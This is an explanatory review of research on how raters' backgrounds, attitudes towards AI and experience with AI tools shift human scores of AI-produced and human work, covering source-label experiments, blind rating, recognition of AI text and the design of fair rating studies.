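# How raters' backgrounds and experience with AI tools affect human ratings of AI-produced work

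## How a rater's history can enter a score

People judge much of the work that AI systems produce. Teachers mark AI-written essays, doctors grade AI-written answers to patients' questions, and researchers use the scores to decide whether a system does the job as well as a person would. A *rater* is someone who scores or compares pieces of work in such a study. Some raters use AI tools every day and others never have. They also differ in what they think of AI and how well they know the work's field. Each of these differences can shift a score, so two groups of raters can reach opposite verdicts on the same work.

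Readers' training can change whether they prefer human or AI literary prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked three AI models from 2024 and a group of writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual US degree in creative writing, for excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. Readers then saw pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by a model, and picked the better-written one without knowing which was which. When the models had worked from a prompt alone, 28 MFA-trained readers strongly favoured the human writing (an odds ratio of 0.13, where 1 means no preference), while 516 college-educated general readers favoured the AI writing (1.82). Those ratios mean the AI text won roughly a quarter of the pairs with the MFA readers and 57% with the general readers. The excerpts came from the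 same pool, so the reversal must come from the readers. The general readers agreed with one another hardly more than chance would produce, though (a kappa of 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.41 among the MFA readers.

Comparisons across separate studies show larger differences but are harder to interpret. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) uses five public datasets of rated stories. In one, business students preferred the AI text in 57.6% of comparisons. In two others, critics and professional writers preferred it in 13.1% and 2.2%. But the students were comparing a small language model with average writers, while the critics and professional writers were comparing GPT-4 with the novelist Patricio Pron, or several models with stories from *The New Yorker*. Some of the difference in preference must therefore come from the writers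 being compared.

### What a rating study measures

Rating studies mainly collect judgements as absolute scores or paired comparisons. With absolute scores, each rater gives each piece a number on a fixed scale. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), raters placed essays on a six-point scale of quality relative to the essays they had reviewed for admissions. With paired comparisons, the rater sees two pieces and picks the better one, as the readers of literary excerpts did. In both formats, researchers usually pool the judgements of several raters, called the *panel*. The standard version of this in creativity research is the Consensual Assessment Technique, in which experts in a field score the work independently. Bianchi, Branchini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* that the technique has a weakness,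 because the consensus depends on who the raters are.

The *source* of a work is who or what made it: a person, an AI system, or both. A *source label* is a statement to the rater about the source, true or false, and the *label effect* is how much the label changes the score given to the same work. In a *blind rating*, the researchers withhold the source. *Recognition* occurs when a blind rater correctly identifies the source from the work itself. A rater's *AI gap* is their average score for AI-produced work minus their average score for human work, so a gap of −0.3 means that the rater scores AI work 0.3 points lower on average. A *moderator* is a characteristic of raters that is associated with a larger or smaller AI gap or label effect.

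### Experience, attitude and expertise

Three possible moderators are easy to confuse. *AI experience* is how often a rater has used AI, for what purposes and with which tools. *AI attitude* is how favourably the rater regards AI in general. *Domain expertise* is the rater's training and practice in the work's field.

Suppose raters are judging AI-written answers to questions about heart medication. A call-centre worker who has to use a chatbot all day at work, but has no strong feelings about it and no medical training, has only experience with AI. A retired bookkeeper who has never used a chatbot, but has read a lot about AI and is thrilled by it, has only a strong attitude towards AI. A cardiologist who has never used AI tools and has no opinion of them has only expertise in the subject. Asking these three "How familiar are you with AI?" would reveal the call-centre worker's experience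 but not the bookkeeper's attitude or the cardiologist's expertise.

In real populations, too, widespread use of AI tools can coexist with distrust of them. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, 84% were using AI tools or planning to, but more of them distrusted the tools' accuracy (46%) than trusted it (33%). *Lower artificial intelligence literacy predicts greater AI receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who understood AI less were more receptive to it, because they were more likely to see it as magical. This finding is about knowledge rather than use, but it is a reason not to guess a rater's attitude from the rater's background.

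*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which more than 11,000 people judged whether each of 50 pictures came from a person or an AI system. They then separately reported their familiarity with human art, familiarity with AI art and opinion of AI art. Self-described experts in human art got 66.9% of the pictures right, compared with 59.0% for people with no familiarity. People with the lowest opinion of AI art were also slightly more accurate than those with the highest opinion (63.9% compared with 60.3%).

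### Four routes to a changed score

A rater's history can enter a score most simply through the rater's reaction to a label saying who produced the work. Cao and Zhou (2026), in *Human or machine?*, gave 60 translation students two Chinese versions of one English text, one by a professional translator and one by GPT-4. Half the students saw true labels and half saw the labels swapped, so each version was labelled as AI for half the students. Versions labelled as AI averaged 12.35 out of 15, and versions labelled as human averaged 13.67. The effect was much smaller in *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, where students rated exam questions slightly lower when the label named ChatGPT, but nearly all the averages lay between about 5.5 and 6 on a seven-point scale. The effect may also depend on what raters are used to. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority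 but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) detected no penalty among code reviewers, 97.8% of whom used AI to generate code.

Raters who aren't told which work is AI-produced may still recognize it, and experience with AI may make that easier. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), five people who often used language models for writing flagged 92.7% of AI articles as AI and 3.3% of human ones. Four people who did not use them for writing flagged 56.7% of the AI articles and 52.5% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Nine people is a small sample, and *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found no link between how often participants used language models and how well they told the texts apart. The results may differ because the second study asked about use of any kind, while the first singled out use for writing. If so,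 it would help to record what raters use AI for as well as how often.

Even wrong guesses about the source can go with different scores. Chen and Zheng's team also reanalysed a poetry experiment by Porter and Machery in which 230 readers rated ten unlabelled poems and then guessed whether a person or an AI wrote each one. The readers guessed right 47.3% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that they scored the poems they believed human 0.89 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than the poems they believed AI-written. Labels shown to other readers in the same experiment moved the score by 0.81 points. The labels caused that change, but the guesses may not have caused the 0.89-point difference, because a reader who enjoys a poem may conclude from the enjoyment that a person must have written it.

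Raters can also differ because they want different things from the work, even when they aren't thinking about AI. Marco and colleagues built a separate statistical model of each reader's preferences from 17 measurable features of the stories, then grouped readers by the features that mattered most to them. One group, mostly lay readers, gave weight to sentence complexity, vocabulary and ease of reading. The other, mostly critics and writers, cared more about range of themes, rhythm and shifts of feeling. Each dataset had its own readers and stories, so the grouping may partly reflect the stories. Still, it is plausible that a fluent, elaborate text with a conventional plot would do well with the first group and badly with the second.

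It is hard to tell whether a rater's score reflects recognition of AI text or the rater's standards. Fine-tuning a model, here by training it further on one author's complete works, removes many of the habits that mark AI prose. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) found that fine-tuning shrank the gap between experts' and lay readers' preferences on writing quality from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7. The experts may no longer have been able to tell which text was the machine's, or they may have been objecting to clichés that fine-tuning removed. Chakrabarty and colleagues offer partial evidence for the second explanation. Among MFA readers, features of style, especially cliché, accounted for only 16.4% of the link between how detectable a text was to AI-detection software and how little they liked it. In their data, the two groups still differed after fine-tuning, with the AI text winning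 58% of quality comparisons among MFA readers and 70% among general readers.

Finally, a rater's history may affect how much effort they put into checking, since raters who trust AI output may check it less than those who distrust it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and made some of them wrong. A week earlier, they had measured attitudes to AI among 1,230 of these people in a seemingly unrelated survey. Sceptics caught more of the wrong figures than people favourable to AI did and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more figures that were right. Checking figures is a different task from scoring an essay, but the result should apply wherever a score depends on how many faults the rater finds.

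A rater's history can affect a score in several of these ways at once. Cao and Zhou's students edited each translation before scoring it, and made an average of 7.48 revisions to versions with the AI label and 6.35 to the others. The label may have lowered the scores directly, or it may have led students to look for faults that then lowered the scores, and the averages can't distinguish between these explanations.

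### Why severity cancels and a background-dependent gap does not

*Rater severity* is a rater's tendency to score all work low or high, whatever its source. It sounds like the obvious danger in a rating study, and for comparing AI with human work it is a fairly mild one. If a strict rater takes half a point off everything, the half point comes off both averages and disappears when one is subtracted from the other. What remains is

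AI gap = (true quality of AI work − true quality of human work) + the rater's own shift on AI work.

In *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human and AI gap* (2025), raters who scored high on a questionnaire about responsiveness to art gave higher creativity ratings overall than raters who scored low, but the pattern across human and AI images was almost the same in both groups. The difference in severity therefore largely cancels out when human and AI images are compared.

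A rater's overall leniency cancels out only if each rater scores both kinds of work. If a rater who averages 3 points gets the AI essays and a rater who averages 4 gets the human ones, the human essays will score a full point higher even when the two sets are equally good. Raters also need to leave room on the scale, because a rater who gives top marks to nearly everything cannot show a preference. Paired comparisons avoid the problem because a rater's leniency doesn't affect which of two pieces they pick as better.

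If a rater is harsher or kinder only to AI work, that shift remains in the gap between the scores for AI and human work. Specialists in educational testing call the general form differential rater severity, which means that a rater treats one subgroup more harshly or kindly than usual. Khamboonruang (2023), in *Detecting Differential Rater Severity in a High-Stakes EFL Classroom Writing Assessment*, studied three teachers who marked 42 students' essays. The most experienced teacher was the strictest overall. The two less experienced teachers marked their own classes more leniently, and each other's more harshly, than their usual severity would predict. Having every teacher mark every essay would deal with differences in overall strictness, but not with a teacher favouring his own class. Statistical models of rater scores often miss such favouritism because they usually treat a rater's severity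 as constant.

The mix of raters on a panel can change how AI work scores against human work. In an invented example, the two are equally good, but raters who never use AI mark AI work down by 0.4 points, for whatever reason, and regular users do not. A strict non-user might average 3.2 for the human work and 2.8 for the AI work, and a lenient one 4.4 and 4.0. For both, the gap (the AI score minus the human score) is −0.4. A panel of eight non-users and two regular users then has an average gap of (8 × −0.4 + 2 × 0) ÷ 10 = −0.32. With two non-users and eight regular users, the average gap is −0.08.

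| Panel | AI gap if true quality is equal | AI gap if the AI work is truly 0.2 better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight non-users, two regular users | −0.32 | −0.12 |
| Two non-users, eight regular users | −0.08 | +0.12 |

In the right-hand column, the two panels reach opposite conclusions. Both rated the same work and no rater changed their mind, yet one study would report that people write better and the other that the AI does. Adding more raters in the same proportions would not fix this. A panel of 800 non-users and 200 regular users would still give −0.32 in the equal-quality case, with a smaller margin of error.

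### When a difference is a bias

*Bias* is a shift in a score that the quality of the work does not justify. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) applies this definition to AI systems that review research papers: doubts about AI-made work can be reasonable, but marking a paper down only because it discloses AI use is bias, since nothing else about the paper has changed.

We can tell that the non-users in the invented example are biased only because the example fixed the true quality in advance. A real study has only the scores. Suppose it finds an average gap of −0.4 among non-users and zero among regular users. Several explanations would produce those same scores. The AI work may be as good as the human work, and the non-users may be rating it unfairly. The AI work may really be 0.4 points worse, and the regular users, through habit or trust, may have stopped noticing. Or it may be 0.2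 points worse, with non-users overstating the difference by 0.2 points and regular users understating it by the same amount.

Test designers faced this problem decades ago with groups of test-takers. Beller (2005), in *Test Bias*, attributes much of the dispute over biased tests to people who treated any difference between groups as proof of bias. The usual remedy is to compare people of equal ability. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Is Difference in Measurement Outcome between Groups Differential Responding, Bias or Disparity?*, add that group membership itself must be the reason for the difference, rather than something associated with it, such as motivation. If the same reasoning applies to rating studies, researchers can call a gap biased only when the AI and human work is of equal or known quality. And if regular AI users on a panel are also younger or more often programmers, researchers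 cannot yet attribute the difference to AI use.

Researchers can give a piece of work a known quality by adding a *planted error*, a fault they can check raters' judgements against. Beck and colleagues could make a similar check because they knew which figures were wrong, and the sceptics' extra corrections turned out to reflect both better judgement and bias.

Taste has no answer key, so whether an influence on a score is justified depends on the purpose of the rating. Zieky (2003), in *A DIF Primer*, gives the example of a question about breast cancer that women find easier than equally able men do. It is fair in a licensing exam for nurses, who all need to know the answer, but might be unfair in a test of general knowledge. Similarly, an MFA reader's dislike of cliché is a sound reason for a low score in a study of what a literary magazine should print, but it makes the score less accurate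 in a study of what most people would enjoy reading.

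## Telling raters that AI made the work

A source label is the easiest influence on a score to study, because a researcher can change the label and leave the work alone. In a label experiment, every rater sees the same piece of work. The researcher tells a randomly chosen half of them that AI made it and the other half that a person did, then compares the average scores. Because the split is random, with enough raters the two halves will be about equally strict, expert and familiar with AI. If their averages differ by more than chance would produce, the label caused the difference.

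One piece of work is enough to measure a label effect, but not to find out whether AI does the job as well as a person. For that, a study needs both AI work and human work, and true labels can then distort the comparison. In this invented example, a different group of raters supplies each average, on a five-point scale:

| | Raters told "AI" | Raters told "human" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI essay | 3.4 | 3.8 |
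| Human essay | 3.2 | 3.6 |

A study that shows only true labels produces the 3.4 and the 3.6, so the human essay scores 0.2 higher. But under either label, the AI essay scores 0.2 higher than the human one, and each essay loses 0.4 when raters think AI wrote it. Measuring both differences requires a *crossed design*, which combines each true source with each stated source to fill all four cells. Cao and Zhou's translation experiment, with its swapped labels, was a crossed design. This design also lets researchers check whether the AI label lowers ratings of AI work more than ratings of human work, which it doesn't in this example.

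*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) tested how authorship labels affect judgments of literary style. Haverals and Martin took thirty passages from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which retells one story in ninety-nine styles, and had GPT-4 rewrite a plain version of the story in the same thirty styles. Then 556 people each compared five pairs of passages, with one passage in each pair from the book and one by GPT-4, and picked the passage that better matched the named style. Some saw no labels, some saw true labels, and some saw the labels swapped. The AI passage won 55.3% of comparisons without labels, 47.8% with true labels and 61.5% with swapped labels.

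Haverals and Martin report a pro-human bias of 13.7 percentage points, which is the difference between the last two figures. Compared with no labels, true labels lowered preference for the AI passages by 7.5 points and swapped labels raised it by 6.2. The 13.7 points are the sum of these two effects, so a true label in an ordinary study would have about half the reported effect. The 7.5-point drop still changed the finding, because raters without labels preferred the AI passages, while raters with true labels had no detectable preference.

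It's less clear how much of this is a reaction to AI. The human label named Queneau and his translator, so some raters may have preferred the version credited to a famous author. Haverals and Martin found the same pattern with plainer labels ("AI-authored" and "Human-authored"), but only AI models judged the work with those labels. In the main experiment, those models had a bias of 34.3 points, much larger than people's. Both labels in a pair always changed together, so the two labelled conditions can't separate a penalty for AI from a bonus for Queneau.

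Labels may matter less when raters can check the work against a rule. One of the exercises bans the letter *e*, and GPT-4's version contained nine. People chose that version 38.7% of the time when it was correctly labeled as GPT-4's and 18.2% of the time when it was labeled as Queneau's, the reverse of the overall pattern. The two groups had only 31 and 33 people, so this is weak evidence at best.

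### The effect on scores for the work

How much an AI label affects ratings seems to depend on the kind of writing. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023) begins with two experiments on text by ChatGPT. In the first, 1,383 US adults read a short piece about the Moon landing, Amelia Earhart or the Mona Lisa. Naming ChatGPT as the author had no detectable effect on their ratings of quality, creativity or enjoyment. In the second, 1,342 people read a poem about impermanence, regret or memory, and the label lowered all three ratings by 0.14 to 0.18 standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread from the average.) Most of that drop came from poems written in the first person.

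The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes 16 experiments with 27,000 people, completed by June 2024. Labeling work as AI-made lowered its ratings by 6.2% on average. The researchers tried to shrink the drop, for instance by making the AI seem more human or presenting it as a collaborator, but nothing worked reliably.

A later experiment, *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), found no clear effect of author labels, which at first seems to contradict the earlier results. The AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two stories of about 200 words each. Each reader saw one story, credited to a human writer, to Claude, or with no author line. Among the 254 readers in the analysis, the average of four ratings (creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend) was 4.72 out of 7 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. Differences of this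 size could easily be due to chance.

But 4.52 is about 4% below 4.72, not far from the 6.2% that Raj's team found. With roughly 80 readers per label, Todasco and Cesare could detect only medium-sized effects, as they acknowledge. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference this small would take about 800 readers per label. Their result is compatible with a small penalty or with none. The low score for the unlabelled stories counts slightly against a penalty, since leaving out an AI label should raise scores if the label lowers them.

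Todasco and Cesare also found a difference between readers that the average does not show. Readers with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story if the label named Claude, but those with a high opinion were not. Each standard deviation of more favourable attitude towards AI was associated with a rise in willingness to recommend of 1.17 points for AI-labelled stories and 0.39 for human-labelled ones. They measured attitude with a single question and report this analysis only for recommendation, so the finding needs replication.

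Ratings also depend on what the label says AI did. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, collected 407 short essays and stories. Some writers had worked alone, some had used ChatGPT to edit their own draft, and others had let ChatGPT write the first draft. Another 786 people then rated six pieces each, from one to five stars, and about half were told how the writer had used ChatGPT. Raters gave both essays and stories lower scores when told that ChatGPT had written the first draft. When told that it had only edited the piece, they gave lower scores to stories but not detectably lower scores to essays.

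Li and colleagues also found that raters disagreed more about the same piece when they knew AI had been used, for essays that ChatGPT had drafted and for stories it had edited. A study that tells raters about AI use may therefore need more raters per piece to get an equally stable average. ChatGPT-drafted essays also made up a smaller share of the highest-rated tenth when raters knew ChatGPT had drafted them. The ranking of stories hardly changed.

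### Two experiments with code reviewers

Two experiments with software engineers give more direct evidence about raters' own use of AI. Phyliss Jia Gai, Jiayi Hou and Yanping Tu ran the first at a large Chinese technology company that had installed an AI coding assistant on every engineer's work computer. Çıtak (2025) reports in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* that after a year, only 41% of the company's 28,698 engineers had ever used the assistant.

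In the experiment, 1,026 engineers reviewed identical Python code. Gai's team told them that the author was a man or a woman and had or had not used AI. Reviewers rated the author's competence at 6.80 on an 11-point scale when they believed the author had worked without AI, and at 6.18 when they believed AI had helped, a drop of 0.31 standard deviations (*d* = −0.31).

Almost all of that drop came from reviewers who had not adopted the assistant. They lowered their ratings by 0.90 points, while the label made no detectable difference to adopters' ratings. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) gives the same split as *d* = −0.46 for non-adopters and −0.02 for adopters. Those two figures average −0.31 only if about two-thirds of the reviewers were non-adopters. If 98% had been adopters and each group had reacted the same way, the average would have been about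 −0.03, and Gai's team would probably have reported no penalty.

Butler and colleagues ran their own experiment at Microsoft, a company close to that second case. In October and November 2025, 447 engineers there each reviewed four pieces of code, each described in a short message. Two of the messages ended by saying that AI had helped generate the code, and the other two ended by saying that it had not. Saying that AI had helped changed ratings of the author's competence by *d* = −0.07, which is not distinguishable from zero.

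| | Gai's team | Butler and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raters | 1,026 engineers at a Chinese technology company | 447 engineers at Microsoft |
| AI use | 41% of the company's engineers had tried its assistant | 97.8% of the raters used AI to generate code |
| Labels each rater saw | One | Two saying AI helped, two saying it did not |
| Stated author | A man or a woman | Gender-neutral name, junior or senior title |
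| Label effect on the author's competence | *d* = −0.31 | *d* = −0.07 |
| Label effect on the code's rating | None detected | None detected |

Butler found no effect at Microsoft, and its sample was large enough to rule out a penalty as large as the one Gai found at the Chinese company. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that the data leave plausible, runs from −0.13 to +0.06 on Butler's scale, where Gai's penalty would be about −0.28. The data don't rule out a penalty about half that size or smaller.

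The Microsoft engineers did react to the author's job title, which the researchers randomly set to either Level 1 (junior) or Principal (senior). They rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when a junior engineer had supposedly written it. Information about an author could therefore affect their ratings, which makes their indifference to the AI sentence more interesting.

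### Ratings of the work and ratings of its author

Gai's reviewers rated the engineer as less competent when they believed AI had helped, but they thought the code was about equally good. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports a 9% drop in the engineer's competence rating, from 6.80 to 6.18. The two averages for the quality of the code were 7.02 and 6.90, a difference that chance could easily produce. LeadDev, a publication for software engineers, wrongly states that the reviewers rated the code 9% worse.

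Gai's −0.31 is evidence that people think less of engineers who use AI, but not that a panel would score AI-assisted code lower. The code ratings suggest that any such effect was small. Adopters and non-adopters may have rated the code differently, as they did the engineers' competence, but Çıtak reports that split only for competence.

A lower opinion of the author need not be a bias, either. If an engineer had help, good code is weaker evidence of the engineer's own skill. Gai's reviewers credited male engineers with 40% of the AI-assisted work and female engineers with 35%, so they had some reason to draw weaker conclusions about both. The difference between men and women is harder to defend. Using AI cost women 0.83 points of rated competence and men 0.41, for identical code, and the difference in credit didn't explain the gap between women's and men's ratings. (Gai told HR Reporter's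 *‘Competence penalty’* that men paid no penalty for using AI, but the reported averages show a smaller one.)

Much of the evidence that people react strongly to AI concerns their opinion of whoever used it. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments in which people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants in total, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Trust fell even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the text. These figures don't measure how people rated the grading or the designs, and a client might trust a designer less but like the logo just as much.

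In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) also asked people to rate authors. In their study, 261 people in Japan read texts such as a thank-you letter or an encyclopedia entry and rated the supposed author. They were then told how much of the text AI had produced and rated the author again. AI had in fact written all the texts. Ratings of the author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability generally fell after the disclosure, most sharply for personal and social writing. Asking the same person twice makes the effect of disclosure easy to measure, but it also makes the purpose of the second questionnaire obvious, so some participants may have changed their answers because they thought they were supposed to.

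One reason for these reactions may be that raters infer from the label how much effort went into the work. Reif (2024) found that observers think less of the ability and motivation of people who use AI, and suggests that this is because AI reduces the effort and ability needed for a good result. Todasco and Cesare's readers thought the story had taken about 148 minutes to write when the label named a human author, and about 6 minutes when it named Claude. Under both labels, readers who believed a story had taken longer also enjoyed it more. This is only a correlation, and readers who liked a story may have assumed someone had worked hard on it.

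If a study is about the work, its questions to raters should be too. An AI label can affect the same raters' answers to "How good is this answer?" and "How competent is the person who wrote this answer?" differently, as it did in Gai's experiment. An average of the two would be hard to interpret.

### Whether familiarity removes the penalty

Together, the two code-review experiments suggest that people stop marking down AI use once they use AI themselves. Butler and colleagues think this probably explains their result, and some other studies have similar findings. In Nakano's experiment, people with higher AI literacy (measured by questions about their ability to use AI, notice where others use it and resist its influence) lowered their ratings of the author less. According to eWeek's report on Reif's research, negative views of AI users weakened when the manager judging them also used AI.

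The evidence about the work itself is more mixed. Li and colleagues split their raters into halves by familiarity with ChatGPT. For pieces that ChatGPT had drafted, the drop in ratings came mainly from the less familiar half, who took 0.39 stars off essays and 0.28 off stories. For stories that ChatGPT had only edited, it came mainly from the more familiar half, who took off 0.26 stars. People who know ChatGPT well may have a better idea of how much it can change when asked to edit. The raters also answered the familiarity questions after rating, so what they had learned about the pieces could have affected their answers.

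In their 2023 experiments, Raj and colleagues found no sign that familiarity with AI tools changed the label effect on stories. For first-person poems, the effect was smaller among people very familiar with such tools, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The samples were large, so if familiarity had greatly affected how people rated short texts in early 2023, the experiments should have shown it more clearly.

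Schilke and Reimann's results are the most direct challenge to the penalty of −0.02 among Gai's adopters. In their combined experiments, people who had favourable attitudes to technology or thought AI accurate lost less trust, but they still lost some. Reimann told Ober that they also recorded how familiar participants were with AI and how often they used it, and that trust fell even among frequent users. One difference is that Schilke and Reimann asked about trust rather than competence, and a person can think a colleague competent but still wonder what else the colleague has left to AI. The settings also differ. Code reviewers can check the code, while a student who hears that a professor grades with AI may have little to go on except the disclosure.

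Technical people are not always more accepting of AI work, either. HSE's *How Do People Perceive AI-Generated Content?*, a summary on the Russian university's website, describes an experiment on answers to popular questions, some of them from the programming site Stack Overflow. Participants tended to prefer the AI answers until they learned the source, and then shifted towards the human ones. The shift was especially strong among software developers, who presumably know AI tools well. The summary gives no figures, so it is weak evidence against Butler's results. But it is consistent with the Stack Overflow survey described earlier, in which both use and distrust of AI tools were common.

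Even the difference between adopters and non-adopters in Gai's experiment does not establish that using AI removes the penalty. Her team assigned the labels at random, but the engineers decided for themselves whether to use the assistant, and whatever led them to that decision may also have affected their ratings. After a year, for instance, 43% of male engineers had adopted the assistant, compared with 31% of female engineers, and adopters were somewhat younger than non-adopters.

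Beliefs about AI could also explain the split. Gai's team asked 919 engineers whether their managers would think less of their coding if they used AI. Of those who expected almost no penalty, 61% had adopted the assistant, compared with 33% of those who expected a large one. The survey asked what managers would think, but engineers may well share that view. An engineer who believes that good programmers don't need AI will probably avoid it and mark down colleagues who use it. Giving that engineer an AI assistant might not change their ratings.

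To test whether experience with AI tools reduces the penalty, researchers could give the tools to a random selection of non-users, wait some months, and then run the label experiment on both them and the remaining non-users. If the group given the tools penalised AI less, experience would be the cause. Neither Gai's team nor Butler's did this.

Comparing the two companies doesn't solve the problem, because they differ in much besides AI use. They are in different countries, and Gai's usage data come from 2024, while Butler's reviews took place in late 2025, when AI coding tools were considerably better and reviewers had more reason to think that AI-assisted code might be fine. Microsoft also sells AI coding tools, and the participants emailed their results to the study's coordinator, so a few may have been reluctant to be seen marking down AI-assisted code. Only about ten of the 447 never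 used AI to generate code, too few to compare users with non-users inside Microsoft.

The experiments also differed in that each of Gai's reviewers saw only one label, while Butler's saw both kinds, so some of Butler's may have realised what the researchers were testing and tried to be even-handed. The authors in Butler's experiment also had gender-neutral names. The penalty at the company in Gai's experiment was about half as large for men as for women, so some of the difference between the studies could come from the gender that Butler's reviewers assumed.

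Finally, some of the Microsoft engineers may have missed the label. Butler and colleagues did not ask participants whether they had noticed it. The job title stayed at the top of the screen next to the author's name and picture, while the AI statement was a single sentence in the message. Some people certainly read it, since 28 of the 238 written comments on AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest. But most comments would not have mentioned AI even if the person writing them had noticed the label, so these counts are a poor measure of how many people did.

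If only some raters notice a label, its measured effect shrinks in proportion. By a rough calculation, more than half the raters would have had to miss the sentence to shrink a penalty of −0.28 to −0.13, the edge of Butler's interval. That seems a lot for such a short message. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, where the author line was directly above the story, 14% of readers could not correctly identify the stated author afterwards. Inattention alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the two companies, but it could help to hide a smaller penalty at Microsoft.

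A panel of regular AI users will therefore probably show a smaller label effect, at least for code. They may still show some effect, though, and giving other raters some practice with AI may not make them respond the same way.

### When to show a label

A study of the work's quality should normally leave off the AI label. The label changes ratings for reasons unrelated to the text, by an amount that depends on who is on the panel. Raters may still recognise AI work without a label, but adding one would not solve that problem.

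A study should label AI-made work if people will see the label in real use. For example, a magazine that plans to label its AI-written stories needs to know what readers will think of them with the label. It should recruit raters from its own readers and test the wording it plans to print, because raters react differently to "drafted by AI" and "edited by AI". If a second group rates the same stories without labels, the magazine can tell how much of any low score comes from the label rather than the stories.

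That second group also makes false labels unnecessary in many studies. Li and colleagues told half of their raters the truth about each piece and told the others nothing, which was enough to measure the effect of disclosure. A fully crossed design needs some false labels, because some raters have to see human work labeled as AI work. Researchers who use false labels should explain the deception afterwards. Nakano and colleagues told participants the real purpose before the second round of ratings and let them leave with full pay. Three of the 264 left.

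The two labels should differ only in the source they name, as "written by a person" and "written by an AI system" do. Comparing a famous novelist's name with "AI-generated" is unfair because the name also carries prestige. Showing each rater only one kind of label makes the study's purpose harder to guess, but it requires more raters than showing everyone both.

After the last rating, researchers should ask each rater who made the work, to find out how many noticed the label. They should keep everyone in the main analysis and report a second analysis without those who answered wrong. Todasco and Cesare excluded 43 of their 300 readers for wrong answers. Among readers who saw one of the two stories with the human label, 27% answered wrong, compared with 12% elsewhere, so excluding them may have undone the balance between groups that random assignment was meant to ensure.

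## Hiding the source and checking whether raters recognise it

Leaving off the label makes a rating blind only if raters can't work out the source for themselves. They can often recognise AI text by its length, layout or phrasing, and human text by its typing errors. Researchers can remove many of these clues before the rating starts, but some are also part of the work's quality. Raters may still recognise the source after this preparation, so researchers also need to ask them afterwards who they think made each piece.

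### Preparing the work

Hiding the source starts with deleting statements that name it. When Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) compared a chatbot's answers about medication with doctors' answers in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, they deleted sentences such as "I am an artificial intelligence". Human work needs similar editing. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026), a study of research proposals, reviewers took citations of an author's own papers and mentions of particular experiments as signs of a human author. But cutting every such detail would also remove the evidence that the author knows the field. A sensible rule is to delete only what states who the author is, and to keep anything a real user would rely on, such as a reference or a warning to see a doctor.

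Length and format are better set before anyone writes, because shortening a finished text can remove its best or worst part. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, gave an AI model the title, subtitle and approximate length of each human article it had to match. In their first batch, the human articles averaged 653 words and the AI ones 625. A later model's articles averaged 814 words, against 728 for the human ones, so it helps to count the words as well as specify a length.

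Liu's team had people and AI models fill in the same one-page template, with a method section of no more than five steps and under 300 words. This removes some clues to the source, but it also organises the human author's plan, so the study can no longer show whether AI models organise plans better. Matching length causes a similar problem. If doctors want short answers, a long answer is a fault that matching hides. Researchers should match length when they want to compare content, but not when they want to know which answers serve users better.

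Spelling and grammar mistakes point to a human author. Russell's most accurate raters knew this and mentioned grammar or punctuation in about a quarter of their explanations. To remove this clue, Liu's team had ChatGPT correct the mistakes in the human proposals and change as little else as possible. But this also removes a real advantage of AI work, which usually has few such mistakes. It may also introduce AI phrasing into the human proposals, so that they are no longer purely human work. An ordinary spelling checker, or a human copy-editor who works on both the human and AI proposals, would avoid adding AI phrasing.

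Disguising the AI work is less promising. Russell's team had GPT-4o paraphrase its own articles sentence by sentence, and a majority vote of five experienced raters was still right about all 60 articles in that batch. The team then gave a newer model, o1-Pro, a guide to the clues the raters relied on most and told it to avoid them. Four of the five raters still identified between 87% and 100% of the AI articles, while the fifth identified none. When a disguise does work, the raters are scoring text that few people would get from the model in ordinary use.

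Each rater should then see the pieces in a different random order, preferably one at a time. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, found that people identified AI text more easily in pairs than singly, although the two formats also used different kinds of text. A rater who identifies one text in a pair also knows the source of the other. Russell's raters judged single articles without their titles, which made it harder to notice that two of them covered the same story. However, raters who judge pieces singly may become stricter or more lenient as they go. Random order doesn't prevent this, but it spreads the effect across the human and AI work.

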